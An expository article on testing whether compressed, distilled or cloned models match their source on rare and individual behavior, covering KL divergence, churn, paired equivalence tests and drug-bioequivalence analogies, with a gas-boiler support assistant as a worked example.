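# Testing whether a copied model matches its source on rare and individual behavior

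## What copies are and why average scores do not settle whether they match

In machine learning and neuroscience, a copy is a system built to behave like another system, called the source. The source may be a language model, a robot controller, a fly or a person. People make copies because the source is too expensive to run, too slow, or available only as a set of recordings. They usually report the copy's average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) next to the source's score. If the two scores are close, they conclude that the copy has kept the behavior that matters.

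That conclusion matters when someone has examined the source and wants to rely on the findings for the copy. A company may run its safety tests on a full-size model and then serve a compressed version to customers. A researcher may study a small copy to learn about a large model, and a neuroscientist may claim that a computer model reproduces a particular animal. All three need the copy to do what the source does, including on inputs that no benchmark contains.

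### Four ways of making a copy

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is the source and the student is the copy. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A classifier computes a number for each possible label, the logit z, and turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

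q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities more evenly. Ordinary training gives a model only the correct label. Distillation trains it to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including the tiny ones on wrong labels, because these carry information about how the teacher generalizes. For example, a good image classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it does so far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot.

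Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognize handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on a standard test. A small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. When the researchers removed every 3 from the data used to train this copy, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on the test's 1,010 threes. Its error rate was about 2% over all 10,000 test images but 13% on the threes. After the researchers adjusted a single parameter, the copy got 98.6% of the threes right, still without any in its training data. So a copy can acquire behavior on inputs that its training data lacked, and it can have a good average score despite a high error rate on one kind of input.

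Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers inside it, with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 leaves at most 16 values for each stored number, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor to limit the rounding error. In the simplest procedure, which needs no training, an engineer runs a small calibration set through the model, picks the scale factors and rounds the weights. If this loses too much accuracy, the engineer can train the rounded model further, on either task data or the source model's output probabilities.

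Behavioral cloning is supervised learning from recorded actions. Each record pairs a situation with the action the source took, and the copy learns to predict the action from the situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use a car at a crossroads to show how this differs from distillation. In cloning, the copy learns from the record "turn right", while in distillation it learns from the source's probabilities of 80% for turning right and 20% for turning left. A cloned driver has to estimate the 80/20 split from many records of similar crossroads, so it cannot recover the split for a kind of crossroads that appears only once in the data. Cloning is usually the only option for copying a human driver, because nobody can observe a person's probabilities directly.

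*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a nervous system from simulating it. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a plausible one, whereas an emulation of the person would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. An emulation can still be inaccurate, and the report treats faithfulness as a separate quantity that has to be measured. Nobody has emulated a person. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's wiring, but Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have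 not uploaded flies".

### Output distributions and KL divergence

Most of these systems can give different outputs for the same input. An output distribution lists the outputs a system could produce for a given input, with the probability of each. For a language model, it is usually the distribution over the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For an animal or a person, an experimenter can only estimate the distribution, by presenting the same situation repeatedly.

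The usual measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a source with distribution P and a copy with distribution Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Take the crossroads again. The source turns right with probability 0.8 and the copy with probability 0.9. Then

KL = 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044

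The result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and swapping the source and the copy in this example gives 0.037. If the copy never turned left, the divergence would be infinite, because the copy would give zero probability to something the source does a fifth of the time. Both drivers are most likely to turn right, so a tester who compared only their most likely action would find perfect agreement.

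KL divergence can distinguish copies that an ordinary score cannot. Xin and colleagues compared two 4-bit copies of one language model on about 8 million tokens of held-out text. They measured performance by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| | Cross-entropy | KL divergence from the source |
|---|---|---|
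| Source | 0.408 | 0 |
| Copy with further training on task data | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| Copy with further training on the source's probabilities | 0.416 | 0.004 |

The first copy's cross-entropy matches the source's to three decimals, so anyone choosing by cross-entropy would take that copy, even though it has drifted far from the source. The drift did show up on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, where the source scored 46.0, the first copy 41.5 and the second 45.6.

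A small KL divergence is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of tokens at which the model's top choice changes grows as the square root of the divergence, up to about 0.25 nats, across nine unrelated families of compression. Cutting the divergence a hundredfold therefore removes only nine tenths of the changed choices. The divergence can also be miscalculated. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the official function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is least reliable for the copies closest to their source, which are the ones a tester most needs to tell apart. Computing the divergence directly from the logits avoided the problem at the 16-bit and 32-bit precisions that the paper tested.

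### Fidelity and performance

Fidelity is how closely the copy's behavior matches the source's, while performance is how well the copy does the task. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) stressed this distinction for distillation in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. They measured fidelity by the share of inputs on which teacher and student have the same top label, and by the KL divergence averaged over inputs. When they distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, the student sometimes scored higher than its teacher. They point out that this can happen only because the distillation failed, since a student that matched its teacher perfectly would make the same errors and get the same score. Imperfect matching is normal, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was always below 100%.

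Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to predict the next move in chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. At a sampling temperature close to zero, the model played at a rating of about 1500. Its predictions blend the habits of many players, and a low temperature makes it choose the most popular move nearly every time. This amounts to a majority vote, in which the other players outvote one player's blunder. The model therefore plays much better chess, but it is a poor copy of any player in the data. At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator would in theory reproduce the average of its players and could not beat the best of them. The weights are the same at both temperatures, so a comparison has to use the settings at which people will actually run the copy.

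A faithful copy therefore includes the source's faults. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied small models that classify the sprays of particles from collisions. On some groups of cases, a small model trained alone did better than the teacher, and distillation moved it toward the teacher's mistakes. This is a drawback for a physicist who wants correct labels, but the intended result for someone who wants a stand-in for the teacher. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, take the same view of emulated people. They say that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too, and that a better reading score would count against the match.

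Passing as a competent system is a weaker standard than matching a particular one. Many systems can play decent chess, but very few would make the same moves as a given player. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to translate motor signals from a nematode worm's wiring diagram into leg movements for a simulated fly. The fly's walking was highly realistic, even though the wiring came from a worm. Competence therefore doesn't show that a system matches its source, although a good match to a competent source does imply competence. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

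### Rare behavior and idiosyncratic behavior

People often loosely call the behavior that an average leaves out the source's "quirks", but the word conflates two properties. Behavior is rare if it appears on a small fraction of inputs or runs, and idiosyncratic if it sets the source apart from comparable systems. It can have either property without the other.

| | Shared with comparable players | Idiosyncratic |
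|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Recaptures when the opponent takes a piece | Opens nearly every game by pushing the same edge pawn |
| Rare | Promotes a pawn to a knight when only that gives checkmate | Misplays one uncommon endgame in the same odd way each time |

Language models have many idiosyncrasies that show up often. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognize which model had written a text with high accuracy. For chat-style models, even the first few tokens helped. A copy could give the same benchmark answers as its source but lose this recognizable style entirely. The childhood memory missing from the diary is the opposite of recapturing a piece, because it seldom comes up and no other person has it.

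Rare behavior and individual behavior call for different evidence. To test for a rare behavior, a tester needs enough inputs, or the right ones, for it to appear at all. Rarity also depends on whose inputs are counted. A fault that only Welsh text triggers is rare among all users but constant for someone who writes in Welsh. To establish that a habit is peculiar to the source, the tester has to compare the source with other systems. A tester who confuses the two properties may search strange inputs for a trait that is visible in every paragraph, or may attribute a rare behavior to the copying process when any similar model would have shown it.

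### A case with 1,000 items

Suppose that source and copy both take a test of 1,000 items, and each gets 100 wrong. They share only 50 of those misses.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Source wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both systems score 90%, so the net difference (the copy's average score minus the source's) is zero. But on 100 items, or 10% of the test, one is right and the other is wrong. This percentage is called churn. Average scores alone can't reveal it, because churn would be 0% if the systems had missed the same 100 items and 20% if they had shared no misses, with both scores still at 90%. In real models, Singh (2026) found in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that typical churn was about five times as large as the typical net difference. Churn is still a coarse measure, because it counts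 the 50 items that both systems got wrong as agreement even if their wrong answers differ.

Now suppose the source also has a behavior that 1 input in 10,000 triggers, and the copy has lost it. If the 1,000 test items are drawn at random from ordinary use, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) that none of them is a trigger, in which case the test gives no information about the loss. Otherwise, the trigger will most likely appear once, and nothing will distinguish it from the 100 items on which the systems already differ. If the people who wrote a benchmark never thought of the trigger, the benchmark will miss it every time. But a service that handles a million requests a day would receive it about a hundred times daily.

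Mean KL divergence can also hide a very large difference on a rare input. Suppose that on the triggering input the source is almost certain to give a particular output and the copy gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence on that input is about ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. Over 10,000 inputs, this adds less than 0.0005 to the mean, about a ninth of the 0.004 that Xin and colleagues measured for their closer copy and described as nearly zero.

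## Stating what must match, on which inputs and how closely

To test the claim that a copy "behaves the same" as its source, someone must first say which behavior has to match, on which inputs and how closely. Published claims usually leave this out. Singh audited 16 statements that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave numbers measured afterwards. None of the 16 specified in advance what difference would count as a failure.

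A testable claim needs a specification, a written statement of what counts as a match, fixed before anyone sees results. As a running example, consider a company that sells gas boilers and uses a large language model to answer its customers' questions. It has distilled this model (the source) into a smaller, cheaper one (the copy). The service handles 20,000 conversations a day. In about two of them (1 in 10,000), the customer describes a possible emergency, such as a smell of gas. The source then tells the customer to leave the building and call the gas emergency line, and the copy must do the same.

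### The parts of a specification

The first step is to state what the copy will be used for, because the other choices depend on it. The company wants the copy to serve customers, so it probably doesn't care if the copy words its greetings differently. A researcher who wanted to use the same copy as a cheap stand-in for studying the source might care a lot.

The tester derives a list of behaviors from the copy's intended use. Each behavior should be described specifically enough that two people reading the same reply can agree on whether it shows the behavior. "Handles emergencies properly" is too vague, but "tells the customer in the first reply to leave the building and call the emergency line" is specific enough.

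The input distribution is the stated population of inputs, with their frequencies, to which a measured rate refers. A referral rate of 99% means little if nobody knows whether the emergencies came from real customers or were made up by an engineer. A rare behavior needs its own distribution of inputs that should trigger it. Both systems also have to receive the same inputs, but Singh found entries on a public leaderboard where the original and the compressed model had answered different sets of questions.

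The specification should also state what the tester can observe. With text alone, the tester has to run an input many times to learn how often a behavior appears. With output probabilities, the tester can calculate the divergence on a single input directly. With access to internals, the tester can check whether the same mechanism produces the behavior, which matters for a claim of emulation but rarely for a copy used in customer service. The specification should fix the scoring rule too, because changing it can change the result. Singh scored the same outputs from one model with a different program for extracting the final answer, and measured accuracy on a set of school math problems went from 23% to 57%.

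The equivalence margin is the largest difference that still counts as a match. Testers declare it before testing, either as a number, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, or as a rule about how much a single reply may differ from the source's.

Finally, the specification states the failure rate it allows and which conversations that rate covers. If the company allowed a failure in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the copy could miss every emergency and still pass. If it allowed failures in 1% of emergencies, the copy could miss about seven a year.

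### Grades of match

| Grade | What must hold | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | The same output for every input | Replacing the source anywhere, even to reproduce a particular past output |
| Identical output distributions | The same probability for every possible output | Carrying over every rate measured on the source, however rare the behavior |
| Bounded divergence | A stated measure of the gap stays under a stated limit | Carrying over rates, with an error that depends on the limit |
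| Equal task results | The same score, within a margin | Using the copy for that task, on inputs like those tested |

An engineer who moves a program to a new computer can reasonably require identical outputs. If the program makes random choices, both versions must also draw the same random numbers. A distilled model will not meet this grade or the next one, so the choice is usually between bounded divergence and equal task results.

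A small limit on KL divergence can still allow large changes in how often a rare output appears. Suppose the source gives a particular output once in 10,000 runs of the same input. A limit of 0.004 nats on that input allows the copy to give the output almost never, or about 45 times as often as the source does. If the limit applies only to the average over inputs, it can also miss a change in behavior on a rare trigger, as the example of the lost behavior showed. A limit of 0.01 nats on every emergency input is much stronger. If the source always refers, the copy must refer at least 99% of the time, because −ln(0.99) is about 0.01.

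Equal task results are the weakest grade of match. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairings of a model and a test. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. This grade is still good enough for many uses, and one specification can require different grades for different behaviors.

### Four ways a rare behavior can go wrong

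Copying a model can remove a rare behavior, add a new one, change how often a behavior appears, or change what triggers it. The table gives hypothetical counts for a million conversations, 100 of which are emergencies. The last column counts how often the model invents a discount code, which is an unrelated fault.

| | Referrals in 100 emergencies | Referrals in 999,900 other conversations | Invented discount codes |
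|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy that lost the behavior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy with a new behavior | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Copy with a changed frequency | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy with moved triggers | 40 | 60 | 0 |

A tester who counted only total referrals would pass the copy with moved triggers, since it makes 100 referrals, like the source. A tester who ran only the emergencies would see the 60 missed referrals but not the 60 false alarms. Neither would notice the discount codes, because the source's records contain no example of them. A tester has to check what the copy does on ordinary inputs to find a new behavior.

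The hardware and software that run a model can also introduce new faults. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and has "strict equivalence standards" for them. Even so, a compiler bug on one kind of hardware affected requests to one model for almost two weeks.

### Average, population and individual bioequivalence

Drug regulators have had to define a match for decades, because generic drugs copy brand-name products. They call two products bioequivalent if the body absorbs the active substance from both at a similar rate and to a similar extent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished three versions of this claim in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001).

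Average bioequivalence compares mean blood levels. Volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and a statistician computes a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the means. The whole interval has to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, where each is 0.223 away from equality, because 1.25 is 1/0.8. Population bioequivalence also compares how widely the levels vary. Individual bioequivalence compares each person's responses to the two products.

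Suppose half of all patients go from a level of 80 on the old product to 120 on the new one, while the other half go from 120 to 80. The mean and spread are the same for both products, so they match on average and as populations, even though every patient's level has risen by half or fallen by a third.

The FDA measures this with the subject-by-formulation interaction, σ_D². Each person's difference is the logarithm of their average level on the new product minus the logarithm of their average level on the old one, and σ_D² is the variance of these differences across people. In the example each difference is +0.405 or −0.405, so σ_D is 0.405. The FDA estimated that a much smaller σ_D of 0.1356 still puts about 10% of people outside the 80–125% range, even if the product means are equal, and that 0.1741 puts about 20% outside.

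According to Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, two American biostatisticians, Anderson and Hauck, proposed individual bioequivalence in 1990 to address whether a patient could safely switch products. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* explains their distinction between prescribable and switchable products. A product is prescribable if it works for patients who have never taken the drug, and switchable if a patient already on another version can change to it. Average bioequivalence is weak evidence that a product is switchable. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence of forty-two, randomly-selected, on-market generic products* cites generics of cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, which met the 80–125% rule even though 38% of the individual ratios of peak blood level were below 80%.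 Some of the spread in these ratios is ordinary variation between doses, so people in a test of individual bioequivalence take each product more than once.

The FDA's 2001 criterion put everything into one number:

[(μ_T − μ_R)² + σ_D² + (σ_WT² − σ_WR²)] / σ_WR² ≤ θ

Here μ_T and μ_R are the mean log levels on the test and reference products, σ_WT² and σ_WR² are the corresponding variances between repeated doses in the same person, and θ is the limit. Dividing by σ_WR² measures the difference between the products relative to the difference between two doses of the reference. For drugs whose levels vary little between doses, a constant replaces σ_WR² as the divisor.

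Few regulators adopted this, and the FDA dropped it from a later guidance in 2003. Schall and Endrenyi report that critics called it a "theoretical" solution to a "theoretical" problem, because nobody had published a case of clinical failure with a product that passed the average test. The American drug makers' association made a similar complaint in *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence (2000)* and objected to the trade-offs within the criterion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, add that the studies cost more and that nobody has adequately checked the thresholds against patients' outcomes. They report that the FDA's guidance of May 2026 describes individual bioequivalence as not currently used, and that population bioequivalence is now used mainly in some laboratory tests.

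The objection about trade-offs is serious. If two products have equal means, and σ_WR² is 0.09, σ_WT² is 0.04 and σ_D² is 0.05, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0, the same as for two identical products. The new product's lower within-person variance offsets its mismatch with individuals, even though nearly a third of people would have average ratios outside 80–125%.

The trade-off problem in this history applies fully to copied models, and it is a good reason to give each kind of difference its own limit. The claim that individual differences in response are only a theoretical problem seems much weaker here. A generic contains the same active substance as the original, whereas a distilled model has different weights throughout. If we treat inputs as the patients, churn is evidence that source and copy respond differently to the same input, and Singh found plenty of it. Repeating a test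 is also far cheaper with a model than with a volunteer, though not when the source is a person.

### Who sets the margin, and whether to copy faults

The FDA says that the 80–125% limits rest on a clinical judgment about which products should stay off the market. Regulators narrow the limits for drugs where small differences are dangerous. Liu and colleagues report that European rules require 90–111% for total exposure to these drugs. Whoever is accountable for harm from a copied model should likewise set its margin, because the copy's maker has an interest in a wide one. A tighter margin requires more testing, and Singh calculates that halving it quadruples the number of test items needed.

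It is much less clear who should decide for an emulated person. Linssen and Koene say nobody knows which test scores would be adequate. They expect people to strike different balances between fidelity and cost, and they want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of tests.

A margin can also be too tight for the source itself to meet. Schall and Endrenyi quote a complaint that, for drugs whose uptake varies a lot, "a drug product may not be found bioequivalent to itself". A tester can check for this by comparing two sets of runs from the source before looking at the copy.

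Two model copies that are each within 2 points of their source can be 4 points apart. Liu and colleagues call this problem "biocreep" in generic drugs, where two generics can both pass against the original while being near opposite ends of the allowed range. If the company later distills a copy from the copy, it should still compare the result with the original source.

As the particle-physics example showed, whether to copy the source's faults depends on the use. Suppose the boiler company's source misses emergencies described in Welsh, and the company wants the copy to catch them. It can list this correction in advance as an intended change, test it separately, and require a match on everything else. Without such a list, the company could too easily call an unexpected difference an improvement afterwards.

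### A specification for the support assistant

| | Ordinary help | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Answering customers in place of the source | The same |
| Behavior | Solves the customer's problem | Tells the customer in the first reply to leave the building and call the emergency line |
| Input distribution | Random sample of the last three months' conversations | Past conversations that gas engineers judged to be possible emergencies, in every language of the service; false alarms counted on the ordinary sample |
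| Observation | Text at the service's normal settings, scored by a fixed rule | The same, with ten runs per emergency |
| Grade of match | Equal task results | Bounded divergence in the choice between referring and not referring |
| Margin | Share of problems solved is within 2 points of the source's | Wording may differ, but the instruction and its timing may not |
| Failures allowed | Source solves the problem and copy doesn't: 5% of conversations | Source refers and copy doesn't: 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Copy refers and source doesn't: 1 in 20,000 other conversations |
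| Intended changes | Corrects outdated warranty terms | Refers emergencies described in Welsh |
| Who sets the limits | Support team | Gas-safety staff |

The referral needs its own column because losing every referral would lower the share of problems solved by only about 0.01 points, which is within the 2-point margin for ordinary help. The limits in the second column allow less than one missed emergency a year and about one false alarm a day. They are separate, so a copy can't make up for missed emergencies by raising fewer false alarms. Checking the limit on missed emergencies with ordinary traffic would take years, so the tester has to collect or write emergency conversations.

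Both limits are relative to the source. If the source refers only 90% of emergencies, a perfect copy will miss about 73 a year. A company that finds this unacceptable has to add a minimum referral rate that the copy must meet whatever the source does.

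## Comparing source and copy item by item

To measure churn, a tester has to give the source and the copy the same items and record both results for each item. Suppose the boiler company randomly samples 4,000 ordinary conversations, has both models reply to each one, and scores whether each reply solved the customer's problem.

| | Copy solves it | Copy doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source solves it | 3,050 | 150 | 3,200 |
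| Source doesn't | 130 | 670 | 800 |
| Total | 3,180 | 820 | 4,000 |

The source solves 80% of the problems and the copy 79.5%. Call the 150 problems that only the source solved losses (b), and the 130 that only the copy solved gains (c). With N = 4,000 conversations,

net difference = (c − b) / N = −0.5 percentage points

churn = (b + c) / N = 7%

### Why answers change in both directions

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) drew attention to flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a language model is compressed. They applied six quantization schemes and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

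The near balance between losses and gains is surprising, because on a question with four options any change to a right answer is a loss, while a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explained this with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best options. Compression adds a little noise to the probabilities, so an answer with a small margin changes easily, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average margin was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers changed more often, and somewhat more than a third of those changes were to the right option, the gains roughly equaled the losses.

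Work from 2026 has made this account more precise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better one. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the gap between two scores, the chance that the preference flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|gap| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one σ flips about 16% of the time and a gap of two σ about 2%. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization scheme, at least 88.9% of flips fell within two σ. For copies that give full output distributions, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) recounts a finding from 19 language models that the flip rate is close to the mean total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities).

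Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, and cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. Testing only the remaining close calls saves money if the question is whether the copy got worse, but it is risky for a claim that the copy matches its source. Churn and net difference are then measured on unusually fragile inputs, so a margin declared for ordinary use no longer applies to either measure. The tester would also miss flips on inputs where the source was confident, which would probably surprise users most.

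### A non-significant difference is not a match

The standard test for a net difference on paired items is McNemar's, from 1947. If source and copy are equally accurate, a changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For the boiler company it is 20²/280 = 1.43, which is not significant. Kübler and colleagues use an exact version that asks how often a fair coin would give at least b losses in b + c tosses. It is good at finding damage. When they quantized part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory and its attention computation, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

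Much of this sensitivity comes from pairing. Most items are easy for both models or hard for both, so treating the two scores as independent samples overstates the standard error of their difference. Kübler and colleagues calculate that at 50% accuracy and 10% churn, the standard error would be about 2.2 times too large.

But a test that finds no significant difference may have had too few items. Suppose the company had used only 200 conversations and found 14 losses and 10 gains. The statistic would be 0.67, far from significant, even though the copy's score would be 2 points lower and a 90% confidence interval for the net difference would run from −6 to +2 points. If this result counted as a match, the company could get a match more easily by testing fewer conversations. A very large test can also find a significant difference that is too small to matter. With 100,000 conversations and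 5% churn, a difference of 0.2 points would be significant, but a company with a 2-point margin has already decided to accept a difference that small.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

An equivalence test assumes that the copy does not match its source unless the data show otherwise. The usual one is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann published in 1987. Regulators still use it for generic drugs, as *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes.

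Give each item a score of −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the observed net difference D. The square of the score is 1 on exactly the items that changed, so its variance is the churn minus the square of the true net difference. When the true difference is small, the variance is almost equal to the churn, and the standard error of D is

SE = √(churn / N)

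For the boiler company this is √(0.07/4,000), or 0.42 points. With a margin m of 2 points, TOST requires both of the following:

(D + m) / SE > 1.645, which rules out a loss of m or more

(m − D) / SE > 1.645, which rules out a gain of m or more

The company's values are 3.6 and 6.0, so the copy passes. With a cutoff of 1.645, each test has a 5% chance of passing wrongly when the true difference is exactly at the margin. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* explains that passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval inside the limits, which is the form of the FDA's rule for generic drugs. The company's interval runs from −1.2 to +0.2 points. Noisy data widen the interval and make the test harder to pass, so the company no longer benefits from testing less.

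### How many items the test needs

The power of the test is the chance that a copy which really does match will pass. Suppose the true net difference is zero. Both one-sided tests pass when D lies within m − 1.645·SE of zero, in either direction, and the probability of this is

power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1

Solving for the number of items gives

n = ((z_α + z_β/2) / m)² × churn

Here β is the accepted chance that a perfect copy fails the test, z_α is 1.645, and z_β/2 is the standard normal value with a probability of β/2 above it. For 80% power, β is 0.2 and z_β/2 is 1.282.

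Singh prints almost the same formula but uses z_β (0.842) instead of z_β/2. The appendix that derives the method explains the choice of z_α but does not discuss z_β. The substitution matters because a copy can fail either one-sided test. With z_β, each test fails 20% of the time, so a copy fails one or the other 40% of the time and the power is only 60%. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses z_β/2 when the true difference is zero and z_β when it is not.

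Singh's main worked example shows the size of the correction. It compares two 4-bit copies of the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 school math problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. One copy was made with a quantization method called GPTQ and the other with one called AWQ. Going from the GPTQ copy to the AWQ copy, 9.12% of items changed from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. The net difference was 0.58 points and the churn 17.66%. For a 2-point margin, Singh's formula gives

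((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.02)² × 0.1766 ≈ 2,730 items

and the corrected one gives

((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.02)² × 0.1766 ≈ 3,780 items

With 1,000 items and this much churn, a single pair of copies could not pass. The 90% interval extends 2.2 points on each side of the observed difference, so it would cross the margin even if the two scores were identical.

The estimate of 3,780 items is optimistic because it is based on a true difference of exactly zero. If the true difference were 1 point, only 1 point of the margin would be left, and the test would need about 10,900 items.

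The correction multiplies all of Singh's sample sizes by about 1.39. The table shows some of them for a 2-point margin, using the median churn that Singh found between compressed models and their originals.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items by Singh's formula | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
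| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All benchmarks together | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily need more items. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compression flipped fewer of its answers, so a test on GPQA needs about a third as many items. A small pilot run can provide an estimate of churn for a new copy.

### How published comparisons measure up

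Singh's figure for churn, about five times the net difference, comes from an atlas of 1,707 comparisons with published item-by-item results. Most of them (1,398) are community-made compressions of models from 2023. The other 309 are one vendor's compressions of Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The Llama 3.1 compressions changed far fewer answers, but the ratio of churn to net difference was nearly the same.

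| | Community copies | Vendor copies |
|---|---|---|
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference (either direction) | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Passed TOST at a 2-point margin | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant by McNemar's test | 26.5% | 6.1% |

Better compression has made copies closer to their sources, but the net difference is no better a guide to churn than before. In about 70% of the community comparisons and 78% of the vendor's, the data could neither establish a match nor detect a difference, partly because many of these comparisons cover a single exam subject with a few hundred questions or fewer.

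In the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the median churn was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a geography test with 198 questions, the copy lost 34 of the source's right answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of the results changed without affecting the score. With so few questions, an exact tie can easily happen by chance, and this copy is not typical. The atlas also contains only what people chose to publish, so we can't infer from it how quantization behaves in general.

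None of the 16 equivalence claims that Singh audited had a margin declared in advance or came with item-level results for the tasks it covered, although three sources had released such results for other tasks. Only 11 claims came with enough information to check the size of the evaluation. Singh estimated the churn for each from similar comparisons in the atlas and concluded that ten evaluations were large enough for a 2-point margin. Singh considered the eleventh, the original GPTQ paper's evaluation of 1,838 items, undecided because a somewhat lower churn would have made it large enough. With the corrected formula, it needs about 1,890 items even at the lower quartile of churn, so it is too small throughout the range Singh considered. The other ten are still large enough. The more serious problem in this sample is therefore that outsiders can't run the paired test, which would only require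 releasing a few megabytes of item-level results.

The comparison of GPTQ and AWQ was part of a larger experiment on how much the choice of calibration set affects results. Singh drew five random calibration sets from the same collection of web text and used each with both methods. He repeated this for four models on two benchmarks. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the calibration set. For Qwen2.5-7B on the math problems, GPTQ's score minus AWQ's was +2.2, +1.6, −2.3, +0.2 and +1.2 points across the five sets.

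Three of these five reversals were on the math benchmark, which has 1,000 items, too few to measure gaps of this size reliably. The other two were on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, so they are stronger evidence. A tester who has certified one compressed copy should therefore not assume that a second copy, made by the same method with a new calibration set, would pass.

Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines for any claim that two models are equivalent:

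1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report churn beside the net difference.
4. Give the number of items used and the number required.
5. Release the results for every item.

This would be a large improvement on current practice and would take little effort. The fourth line should use the corrected formula. But the third line only requires reporting churn, so a copy could meet the standard with any amount of churn.

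### Setting a limit on churn

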